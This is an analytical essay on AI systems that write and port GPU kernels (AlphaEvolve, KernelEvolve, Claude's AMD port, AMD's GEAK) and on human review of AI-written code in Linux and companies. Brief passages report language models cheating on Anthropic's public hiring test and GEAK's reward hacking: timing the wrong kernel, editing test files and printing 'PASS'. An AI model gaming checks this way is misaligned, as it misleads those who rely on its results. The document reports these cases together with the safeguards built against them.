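Even if this kernel took no time at all, Google would save only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Large language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, so this kernel must handle only a small part of that work. If Google made every part of the run 23% faster, training would take 19% less time. That is unlikely, because some other kernels are probably closer to the roofline already, and large runs also spend time moving data between chips. But the 1% saving, which would shorten a 100-day run by one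 day, came from one rule for one kernel, so using the method on other kernels could save more.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and here Google measured the effect on the whole fleet directly. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

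−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Say a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. One with 4 processors and 64 GB free has m = 0.125 and a score of about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, because on the other it would use up the processors much faster than the memory. This rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. It considers only processors and memory, so it is unclear how much of the recovered capacity helps to train AI models.

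### Attention code, a chip circuit and later results

AlphaEvolve also worked on code that a compiler had already optimised. Google serves one of its important transformer models on GPUs. Google's XLA compiler translates the model's attention kernel into an intermediate representation that engineers don't normally edit, and AlphaEvolve edited this representation directly. For one configuration of the model, the attention kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. A program compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

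Novikov and colleagues do not say what share of serving time this kernel takes. If it took 20%, the 32% gain would make the whole service about 5% faster. They also don't report that Google put the new kernel code into use, though they do report this for the tiling and scheduling rules.

AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit probably made no difference to how good the finished chip will be. It removed some unnecessary bits from the Verilog code (Verilog is a language for describing circuits) of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But synthesis tools, which later turn Verilog into a network of logic gates, found the same improvement independently.

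A year later, Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to optimise the design of its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, mentions a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. This description hardly fits removing a few unnecessary bits, so he may mean a different circuit. Google doesn't say how much power or chip area the design saved.

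The update reports several other gains inside Google:

- AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a cache should discard when it is full. This took two days, compared with months for people.
- The Spanner database now writes 20% less data to storage for each request.
- New compiler strategies made software almost 9% smaller.

There is no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud repeats the original 23% and 1% in its offer of AlphaEvolve to customers.

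Some of those customers gained far more than Google did. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery, made its models of atomic forces about four times as fast to train and to run. Their original code probably had much more room for improvement than a Gemini kernel that experts had tuned.

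Google's internal figures are hard for outsiders to verify. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the white paper soon after it came out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025). He calls the savings impressive but writes that Google provided too little information for him to evaluate them. He also wanted to know how much human time and computing power the results took, and how many attempts failed.

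People outside Google have been able to test the method itself. Any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on its own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Open-source versions appeared much earlier, and one of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

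*Waypoint* (2026) comes closest to repeating the Gemini experiment. It used another open version, OpenEvolve, to develop a rule for choosing tile sizes in matrix multiplication on ordinary processors. After 100 rounds, the rule chose tiles 18,851 times faster than an exhaustive search, and their estimated running time was at most 1.94% longer than that of the best tiles. The running times came from a mathematical model of the processor, whereas Google timed its kernels on real chips. The result therefore shows that the approach works outside Google, but it doesn't confirm Google's 23% figure.

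### Meta's kernels for three kinds of chip

Unlike Google, which had a working kernel and wanted a faster one, Meta often has no kernel for the chip it wants to use. It ranks advertisements with over 1,500 models, which run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* paper (2025), an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one of these platforms, and a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

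The models also use more than 200 operations to prepare their input, such as sorting values into ranges or shortening lists. These need little arithmetic, but if even one lacks a kernel for some chip, Meta can't run the whole model on that chip and has to prepare the data on separate servers. For one model on MTIA, adding such servers raised the time within which 99% of requests finish from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Extra network delay accounted for 10 to 20 milliseconds of the increase, and the whole process has to stay under 100 milliseconds. So even a mediocre kernel can be very valuable if the chip would otherwise have no kernel for that operation.

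Meta built an agent system called KernelEvolve to write these missing kernels and speed up existing ones. It searches through a graph of kernel versions. One rule selects the version to continue from. The system then builds a prompt from the latest results and the documents relevant at that point, and a language model writes the next version in Triton or another kernel language. A scoring function rates each version, and another rule decides when to stop. The search tries hundreds of candidates per session, according to sysdesign-wiki, a website that summarises Meta's account. Since language models were not trained on code for Meta's private chips, the team added a knowledge base that explains the hardware's constraints.

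KernelEvolve produced correct code for all 250 *KernelBench* tasks, and for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three platforms. It did much better on unusual hardware than AutoKernel did on the Iluvatar chip. Good documentation and a long search may make up for the lack of training data. But Meta knows its own chip better than any outsider could, the two systems faced different tests, and Meta's 100% measures correctness, not speed. The largest speed-up over PyTorch was 17-fold.

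Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports results for two complete models. On NVIDIA GPUs, the advertising model Andromeda handled over 60% more requests in the same time. On Meta's own chip, the training throughput of another advertising model rose by over 25%. According to sysdesign-wiki, Andromeda had already used torch.compile and vendor libraries, so the baseline was much better than plain PyTorch. The site gives no baseline for the training result, so that gain is harder to judge.

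Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much of each model must have changed. A throughput of 1.6 times means that the same work takes 1/1.6 of the time, a saving of 37.5%. A throughput of 1.25 times means a saving of 20%. The table shows what share of the original running time the improved kernels must have taken, depending on how much faster they became:

| Result | Time saved | Kernels 1.23 times as fast | Kernels 2 times as fast | Kernels 17 times as fast |
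|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini training | 1% | 5.3% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Advertising model, training on MTIA | 20% | impossible | 40% | 21% |
| Andromeda, serving on NVIDIA GPUs | 37.5% | impossible | 75% | 40% |

Speeding up every part of a model by 23%, the gain for Google's kernel, would not have been enough to produce either of Meta's results. KernelEvolve must have made a large part of Andromeda much faster, which is plausible for an advertising model. If AI-written kernels could address 58.2% of Andromeda's running time, the highest share that Agarwal and colleagues found for a recommender model, that part became 2.8 times as fast on average. Agarwal and colleagues projected a far smaller total gain for their recommender, so Meta either found much slower code to improve or searched much harder. Some of the 60% may also come from lower memory use, which lets a GPU process more requests at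 once.

With 60% more throughput, Meta can serve the same traffic on 37.5% fewer GPUs. The effect on overall AI progress is less direct, because language models have fewer neglected operations. Both production figures are Meta's own. The paper appeared at ISCA, a peer-reviewed conference on computer architecture, but reviewers normally can't rerun a company's production systems.

### Anthropic's training-code test

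Anthropic reports the largest speed-ups, but its figures are also the easiest to misread. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

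These numbers do not mean that Anthropic can train its next big model 52 times more cheaply. Code that becomes 52 times as fast runs in 1.9% of its original time, so the other 98.1% was avoidable. If Claude left the amount and type of arithmetic unchanged, the original code must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed, because no program can use more than 100%.

Companies spend too much on chips to run their largest training jobs at 2% utilisation. If a large training run already reaches 40%, perfect code would make it 2.5 times as fast, and real code would achieve less. The FlashAttention-4 kernel reaches 71% on a B200, so better code could make it at most 1.4 times as fast. A program can exceed these limits by doing less arithmetic, as some of the Muon kernels did, or by using numbers with fewer bits. But fewer bits can make the trained model worse, so someone would have to check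 the model's quality as well as the program's speed.

Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not take it for a real-world training speed-up. The company considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative.

The comparison between models is convincing if Anthropic kept the test the same. Claude went from slightly below the human mark to far above it in 11 months. The comparison with a person is weaker because it shows how long someone needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, but not how much faster the same person would make the code in a week. A good engineer who found a fourfold speed-up in one day would be unlikely to stop there if the code still wasted most of its running time.

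The result may matter more for small experiments than for large training runs. Researchers often write code to test an idea quickly, run it a few times and never tune it. This code can be very slow, and if Claude speeds it up cheaply, the same chips can run more experiments. But Anthropic has not shown that its test resembles this kind of code, and all the figures come from its own runs.

### A hiring test that anyone can run

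Another of Anthropic's tests is open to outsiders. Since early 2024, the company has given applicants for its performance engineering team a program to speed up on a simulated AI chip. Tristan Hume designed the test and wrote the simulator in Python, modelling the chip loosely on a TPU. Programmers have to manage the chip's fast memory by hand, pack several instructions into each clock cycle, and apply single instructions to many numbers at once. The program follows many paths through a tree-shaped data structure, so the test requires no knowledge of AI. The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so lower is better.

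More than 1,000 people have taken the test. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better to leave the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume made the test harder and cut the time to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score even on the new version. (That person had used Claude 4 heavily.) Hume gives these results:

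| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session, about equal to the best person in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

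The newer model did better in an ordinary session than the older one did in many hours. More time and a better harness then reduced Opus 4.5's count by another 24%. The fastest human solution, from someone with unlimited time, was still substantially better than any of these. These results predate Mythos Preview, and its jump on the training-code test suggests that the human lead may since have shrunk or disappeared.

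Opus 4.5 also had trouble recognising when it could still improve its code. In Hume's first trial, it passed the hiring threshold in less than an hour and then stopped, treating memory bandwidth as a hard limit, as most people do. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, but not how to reach it, it found the trick that gets around the limit. It needed only that target, whereas models in *D2K-Bench* needed hints about the design of the expert kernels.

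Hume next tried a problem from his own work, rearranging data in a TPU's registers without making different parts of the chip compete for the same memory. Opus 4.5 found an approach he had not thought of, which avoided the problem altogether. He ruled that approach out, but when given more time to think, the model solved the intended version too. He suspects it succeeded because engineers on many platforms have struggled with the same problem, which gave it plenty of examples to learn from. He finally chose puzzles with a tiny and very odd instruction set, in which people could still beat Opus 4.5. Hume regrets that the new test resembles the job less.

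Anthropic published the original test in January 2026, so anyone can repeat the measurements. The simulator counts cycles exactly, which avoids the timing errors that affect real kernels. But language models can still cheat. Anthropic (2026) added warnings about this to the public repository two days after the first upload, so very low cycle counts need checking.

The test covers only part of the job. One of the first people Anthropic hired through it soon had to work around a launch-blocking compiler bug caused by index calculations too large for 32 bits. Hume writes that the company still needs more strong performance engineers. These engineers now spend more time debugging difficult problems, designing systems and finding ways to verify them, and simplifying Claude's code.

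## Moving Claude to AMD chips in three days

Anthropic runs Claude on several makers' chips, and each kind needs its own kernels. In November 2026 the company told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had written or ported almost all the kernels for part of one model on AMD's MI355X GPUs in about three days. Anthropic says this usually takes dozens of engineers six to twelve months (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*). If ports now take this little work, NVIDIA could lose much of the protection CUDA gives it, because customers have long found it expensive to move their software elsewhere.

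### Why customers stay with NVIDIA

A researcher who writes ordinary PyTorch can already use an AMD GPU with few changes, because PyTorch has kernels for both NVIDIA and AMD chips. Lower-level code is harder to move, and large AI companies write much of their own. They have tuned kernels for the tensor cores and memory of particular NVIDIA chips, and an AMD GPU can't execute the resulting instructions. Their programs also call NVIDIA's libraries, such as cuBLAS and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. AMD's ROCm platform has counterparts for most of these, but they may be slower or fail in unusual cases that a program depends on.

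Engineers also have to learn new profilers and debuggers. Someone who has used NVIDIA's profiler for ten years can often see quickly why a kernel is slow, but much of that skill doesn't carry over. Most of the example code and forum answers that people and language models learn from are also about CUDA.

Bad experiences have added to the caution. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X but skipped the next two chips because of unreliable memory and poor software. Microsoft has since announced that it will deploy the new MI455X. The three work with SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that once gave AMD no chance of catching up with NVIDIA. They now see a great chance, provided AMD can fix its manufacturing problems and its shortage of test machines.

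### What a port involves

To serve a language model on another maker's GPUs, a team has to do roughly the following:

1. Get the driver, compiler and framework to support the chip. AMD added basic support for the MI455X to PyTorch in July 2026, but without automatic tests on the chip and without several of the most important kernels.
2. Translate the calls to CUDA and its libraries into calls to their ROCm counterparts.
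3. Rewrite the kernels that depend on NVIDIA's hardware.
4. Convert the model's numbers if the new chip uses a different format. For 4-bit numbers, the MI355X supports only a format in which 32 numbers share a scale factor, which has to be a power of two. NVIDIA's format has a finer scale factor for every 16 numbers.
5. Compare the results with those from the old chip, first for each kernel and then for the whole model.
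6. Make many GPUs work together, since large models don't fit on one.
7. Profile the system and tune it until it is cheap enough to run.
8. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the framework or the driver changes.

Agents can check each new kernel against the old one, much as they checked CCC against GCC. Anthropic had also moved Claude between different chips before, so its engineers knew which parts cause trouble.

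But checking each kernel separately isn't enough. Shan and colleagues describe a kernel in AMD's own library that used memory before it had been given a starting value. With few simultaneous requests, DeepSeek-R1 still wrote fluent text, but it scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. AMD fixed this in June 2026, but a smaller error remained a month later. With exactly 64 simultaneous requests, the model scored about 80%, compared with about 94% at every other load in the tests. A team that tested only with 32 and 128 requests would have missed it.

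### What HIPify leaves undone

AMD's translation tool, HIPify, automates much of step 2. It converts CUDA code into HIP, AMD's version of C++ for GPUs, which closely resembles CUDA. One version replaces names in the text, so `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`. Another first analyses the program with a compiler, which makes it more reliable on complicated code. A simple kernel, such as the one for `a + b`, may need no other work.

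HIPify can't turn PTX inside a kernel into AMD instructions, and it can't replace a library that has no AMD counterpart. It also preserves assumptions that may be false on AMD hardware, such as the size of the fixed groups of threads that execute the same instruction together. These groups have 32 threads on NVIDIA GPUs and 64 on the MI355X.

Suppose 64 threads each hold the number 1, and a kernel has to add them up. In each group, threads add numbers from 16 places further along, then from 8, 4, 2 and 1 places. After these five steps, the first thread holds the sum of 32 numbers. The first thread of every group then adds its sum to the final result. If the programmer wrote out the five steps but let the system determine the group size, this happens:

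| | NVIDIA GPU | MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Threads per group | 32 | 64 |
| Groups needed for 64 numbers | 2 | 1 |
| Sum in the first thread of each group | 32 | 32 |
| Final result | 64 | 32 |

On the MI355X, the kernel needs a sixth step, which adds numbers from 32 places away. Without it, the translated code compiles and runs but gives the wrong answer.

Code that gives the right answer may still be slow because it was designed for the old chip. Each section of the MI455X has 320 KB of fast memory that the programmer manages, compared with 228 KB on the H100. A tile that exactly fills this memory on the H100 would leave more than a quarter of it unused on the AMD chip. HIPify doesn't redesign kernels, so until recently steps 3 and 7 needed experts.

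### From a weekend in July to the share sale in November

Anthropic first described its port at AMD's Advancing AI event in July 2026. Tom Brown, its co-founder and chief compute officer, said he had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal software for serving Claude to run on AMD hardware. Shan and colleagues report that he used the command "/goal", which gives the agent an objective to keep working towards.

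The two companies had just agreed that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (*Anthropic to Deploy 2 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs*, 2026). They will also use Claude to speed up ROCm development and optimise programs for AMD's chips. Both companies therefore benefit if people believe Claude is good at this work.

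In November, Anthropic made a more precise and narrower claim to investors, saying only that prompt processing for one model had reached "a useful level of performance" on the MI355X. This may be the same work Brown described, since three days is about the length of a long weekend. If so, the July description, "the internal software for serving Claude", was too broad.

### What the three days did not cover

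A language model answers in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates the answer one token at a time. Both phases use the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training), but they place very different demands on the chip. Take a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, which the model applies to n tokens together. If every number crosses the memory bus only once, the kernel performs

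4,096 × n / (4,096 + 2n)

operations per byte. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, this is about 1,638. For a single new token it is about 1, because the chip has to read the whole matrix to do very little arithmetic. Even if the server generates tokens for 64 users together, it rises only to 62. So arithmetic usually limits the speed of prompt processing, while memory usually limits generation. The two phases need differently tuned kernels, and Anthropic made its claim only about prompts.

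Prompt processing can still be useful by itself. Many companies process prompts on one machine and write answers on another, with the first sending its intermediate results to the second. Shan and colleagues estimate that these results take up 290 MB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens on DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic could therefore use AMD's GPUs for prompts and other chips for answers, if it can move the data between them quickly enough. AMD has announced a plan with the chip maker Cerebras to divide the work this way.

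"A useful level of performance" could mean almost anything. SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of how fast different chips serve the same models. The day after DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026, an MI355X could run it at 20.4 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports 2,256 tokens per second on the same chip 26 days after the release, 110.5 times as many. The speed for each user also rose, from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens per second. AMD (2026) credits systematic work on the kernels and the serving framework. A company that had stopped at the first working version would have needed over a hundred times as many GPUs for the same traffic. Anthropic has given no number, so nobody outside the company can tell where its port falls between these two extremes.

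Anthropic also gave no comparison with the same model on NVIDIA's chips, and nobody independent has checked the result. The figure of six to twelve months is an estimate too, since no second team did the port by hand. If it includes generation, several models and the tests that a production service needs, it covers far more work than Claude did in three days.

Anthropic had a strong reason to present the port well. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that the company was trying to raise up to $64.4 billion from its share sale and another $26 billion privately. Its spending commitments had reached nearly $901 billion, mostly for computing power and chips. Investors will worry less about this spending if the company can switch to whichever supplier is cheapest. Anthropic probably didn't invent the result, since a false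 statement to investors can lead to expensive lawsuits, but there is a greater risk that it picked its best case.

SemiAnalysis's experience makes the claim more believable. Shan and colleagues use Claude Code and Codex to get new models running on many kinds of chip. The agents fetch the published instructions, start the tests, monitor the machine and look for the cause when something fails. With some guidance, the agents have also fixed errors in widely used serving programs and added missing features for AMD's chips, including support for a more compact number format. Shan and colleagues say their team, the equivalent of 2.5 engineers, could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier. But these were mostly repairs to existing software, and porting almost every kernel is a bigger job.

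Anthropic did its port on AMD's MI355X but is buying the MI455X, and porting to that chip will be a better test. The newer chip has a different instruction set and runs threads in groups of 32, as NVIDIA's chips do. Many kernels written for the MI355X will need rewriting, and the software for the MI455X is much less mature. If Claude can again do most of the work in days, and for complete models in production, that will be much stronger evidence than the first port.

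### AMD's own agents

AMD started using AI to write kernels before its deal with Anthropic. In August 2025, its agent GEAK ("Generating Efficient AI-Centric Kernels") was tested on 30 kernels that experts had already written for AMD's chips. It got 19 right, and its code ran at 0.92 times the experts' speed, according to Downing. A port would also need the other 11 kernels to work.

By July 2026 GEAK was part of ROCm.ai, a collection of tools that help agents write and tune code for AMD's chips. A program called Hyperloom profiles a complete service, finds the kernels that take the most time, and has GEAK and other agents improve them. It accepts a new kernel only if it makes the whole service faster. This check addresses the gap that *FastKernels* found between performance in isolated tests and in complete systems.

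According to GEAK's records, its rewrite of matrix multiplication for text generation made a service on the MI355X 21.8% faster overall. GEAK could not make the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token, much more than 1.1 times as fast as before. Comparing the 21.8% gain with the 2025 result doesn't show how much GEAK has improved, because the 2025 test compared single kernels with expert code, while the newer figure compares a whole service with its earlier version.

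Much of the engineering goes into preventing reward hacking. An early version of GEAK sometimes timed the original kernel instead of the agent's, which made the score meaningless. AMD fixed this and added a mode that discards any changes the agent makes to the test files. Another tool looks for programs that just print "PASS" and blocks calls to AMD's tuned libraries when the task is to write a new kernel.

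AMD's larger problem is a shortage of its own GPUs. An agent has to run its code on real hardware, and Shan and colleagues say that one engineer may now run dozens of agents at once. If each of 24 agents needs a server with eight GPUs, one engineer needs 192 GPUs. AMD was adding 2,000 GPUs for its developers in July and planned another 6,000 later in the year. Together, those would be enough for only about 40 such engineers. NVIDIA has over ten times as much stable capacity for this purpose. AMD has enough machines for work on a single server, so the shortage mainly affects software that spreads a model over many servers. AMD's managers also took machines away from the team that tests vLLM, and vLLM's automatic testing got worse as a result.

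### Two other ways off CUDA

OpenAI is taking a different route with Triton, which it develops. Triton's compiler can produce code for both NVIDIA's and AMD's chips from the same source. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) reports that the two companies are using Triton with ROCm to optimise GPT models for the MI455X. OpenAI expected to start using its first AMD racks in the last quarter of 2026, and it also has its own chip, called Jalapeño. Triton reduces the dependence on CUDA without any agents, but people or AI still have to tune the kernels for each chip and make the compiler produce fast code for it. AMD's account gives no figure for how much of this work AI does.

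D-Matrix makes chips for running AI models, and Infinity's boldest claim is that it used AI to produce a software stack for them in ten hours. This would be more impressive than the AMD port in one respect, because the AI would have had far less public code to learn from. But a stack that runs one model slowly is far from one that customers can rely on. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know which models run, how close they come to the chip's roofline, and how much of the compiler and testing software already existed when the ten hours began.

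### Will cheap ports hurt NVIDIA?

If agents can port software in days, existing CUDA code no longer keeps customers from leaving NVIDIA. A company could get prices from several chip makers, port its model to each chip and buy the cheapest. NVIDIA's advantage in staff would also matter less. Shan and colleagues argue that agents help AMD in this way, and that AMD also benefits because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that finds a bug in AMD's compiler can read the code and fix it, but if the bug is in NVIDIA's closed-source cuBLAS library, the agent has to work around it or wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

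Ian Buck, the NVIDIA executive who created CUDA, argues instead that agents will increase its use because its libraries and tools are the best to build on. Agents, like people, work better with good documentation, reliable error messages and fast libraries for most operations. AutoKernel's poor results on Iluvatar's chip support his argument, but KernelEvolve did well on Meta's private chip once the team had documented it, so other chip makers can probably reduce this disadvantage by documenting their chips.

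Agents also make NVIDIA's own engineers faster. When the model MiniMax-M3 came out in 2026, AMD took the lead in serving it within days of the release, but AMD acknowledges that NVIDIA caught up fast. Faster kernel writing may therefore improve both companies' software without much changing the gap between them.

The software that keeps customers with NVIDIA has also changed, because the hard part of serving a large model is now coordinating many servers, for instance when each holds only some of the model's subnetworks. Software for NVIDIA's chips has been able to combine this setup with using separate machines to process prompts and generate answers since early 2024. AMD's first public version came in January 2026. Shan and colleagues find that AMD's individual optimisations often work separately but fail when combined, and that five or six engineers write most of the code for one of its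 key communication libraries. Agents are harder to use here because each test ties up many GPUs. Anthropic's claim about kernels is little evidence about this part of the job.

Sales figures will not settle the dispute. A month after its AMD deal, Anthropic agreed to rent $45 billion worth of NVIDIA computing capacity over six years, according to a Reuters report cited in Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD*. That could mean NVIDIA's software is still better, or just that Anthropic needs every chip it can get. AMD's sales are just as hard to interpret, because a customer might accept quite bad software in exchange for AMD shares. AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta shares that could be worth about 105% of what they pay for their chips, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600.

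A more informative test would be to give the same agent a new model, the same budget and equally good access to an NVIDIA and an AMD system, then measure the cost per token after three days and after a month. If AMD's system kept falling behind, especially on many servers, that would support Buck. If the costs ended up close to what you'd expect from the two chips' hardware and prices, software would no longer be much of a barrier.

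InferenceX already provides some of this evidence by recording how long each chip takes to perform well on a new model. AMD needed many months to approach NVIDIA on DeepSeek-R1 when separate machines processed prompts and generated answers, but it was competitive on MiniMax-M3 almost from the start. If AMD is competitive as quickly with the MI455X, which has a new instruction set and few finished kernels, that would be strong evidence that companies serving large models are becoming less dependent on CUDA. Smaller customers, who can't afford weeks of testing on hundreds of GPUs, might stay with NVIDIA for longer.

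## Who reviews the code: Linux, Bun and production kernels

If agents port a set of kernels in three days and people then need three months to check them, the checking limits how fast the work goes. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours writing a change and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. By Amdahl's law, even if AI wrote the change instantly, they could produce at most five times as much, and less if the AI's code took longer to review. To go faster, people have to spend less time on each review, either by leaving more of it to machines or by checking less carefully.

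### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the paper estimates that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

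More developers were active by then, so the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which roughly matches the growth in reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

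Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. That is reassuring, but it is a weak test because it misses unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. also treat the company as a best case. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only about 12% in those started before 2022, too little to distinguish from zero. Established compilers and operating systems are probably more like the older repositories.

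Human review is also patchy in open-source projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects run by AI developers themselves, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with one. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many agents. But it was already only about 50% for these contributors in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference.

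### Linux: a person signs every patch

Linux still requires a person to take responsibility for every change. A developer normally emails a proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the part of the system it affects. Other developers comment, the author revises the patch, and a maintainer who is satisfied adds it to a branch of the code. The maintainer later sends a batch of patches to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who merges them into the official version. New features go in during a merge window of about two weeks after each release. The next six to ten weeks are for fixes, with a new test version (a release candidate) roughly every week.

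Each Linux kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line or sending anything themselves. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. An AI tool that finds a bug should normally also produce a working fix and a program that triggers the bug, and state anything it could not test.

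Contributors also had to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, starting with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the rule because few people complied. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3, about 10%, carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors use language models. So nobody knows how much of the new code AI writes. Laurent Pinchart, a Linux developer, wanted to require disclosure in some other form, since contributors may now refuse to answer when a maintainer asks about AI. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used.

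Bug reports became a problem early in the year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, told the Register in *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026) that AI-generated security reports used to be obviously wrong or low-quality, but that real ones had started arriving about a month earlier. By May there were so many that Torvalds called the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools, and most reports to the security team concerned ordinary bugs. Many of the reports were still valuable. TechSpot (2026) reports that developers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities in each Linux release, up from about 500.

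AI-written patches have also added to the reviewers' work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (2026) quotes Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews memory-management code, as saying that AI now accounts for "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". In November he limited his reviews to the areas he maintains, partly because of AI. Torvalds puts more of the blame on people who don't know Linux or how to use the tools, and advises maintainers to give those people's patches low priority.

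The flood of bug reports may be temporary. In BPF, the part of Linux that runs small checked programs inside the kernel, developers now fix bugs faster than new reports arrive, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Torvalds thinks most other areas haven't reached that point. Kroah-Hartman expects the flood to last about 18 months, until most of the old bugs are gone. Reviewers would still have to handle AI-written features and the new bugs that come with them.

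Even the fixes need careful review. In late November Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, sent Torvalds 41,197 new lines midway through the period for fixes. Most were tests, meant to make AI-generated patches safer to check, and Ts'o described most of the bug fixes as AI-generated. Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) summarises Torvalds's objection. A long-hidden bug is subtle, so its fix changes subtle code and may well be wrong too. A huge late batch leaves less time to find such mistakes before the release. Torvalds merged the batch anyway, without running the new tests, but said he would ignore the next request like it.

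Linux developers also use AI to review patches. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main mailing list and several others. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google, his employer, provides the computing power. In a test on 1,000 recent bugs in the official code, Sashiko found 53%. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the system can catch bugs that people miss. The test doesn't show that it is better than people overall, because the sample contains none of the bugs that people caught in time. The 53% also doesn't account for false alarms, which take up maintainers' time.

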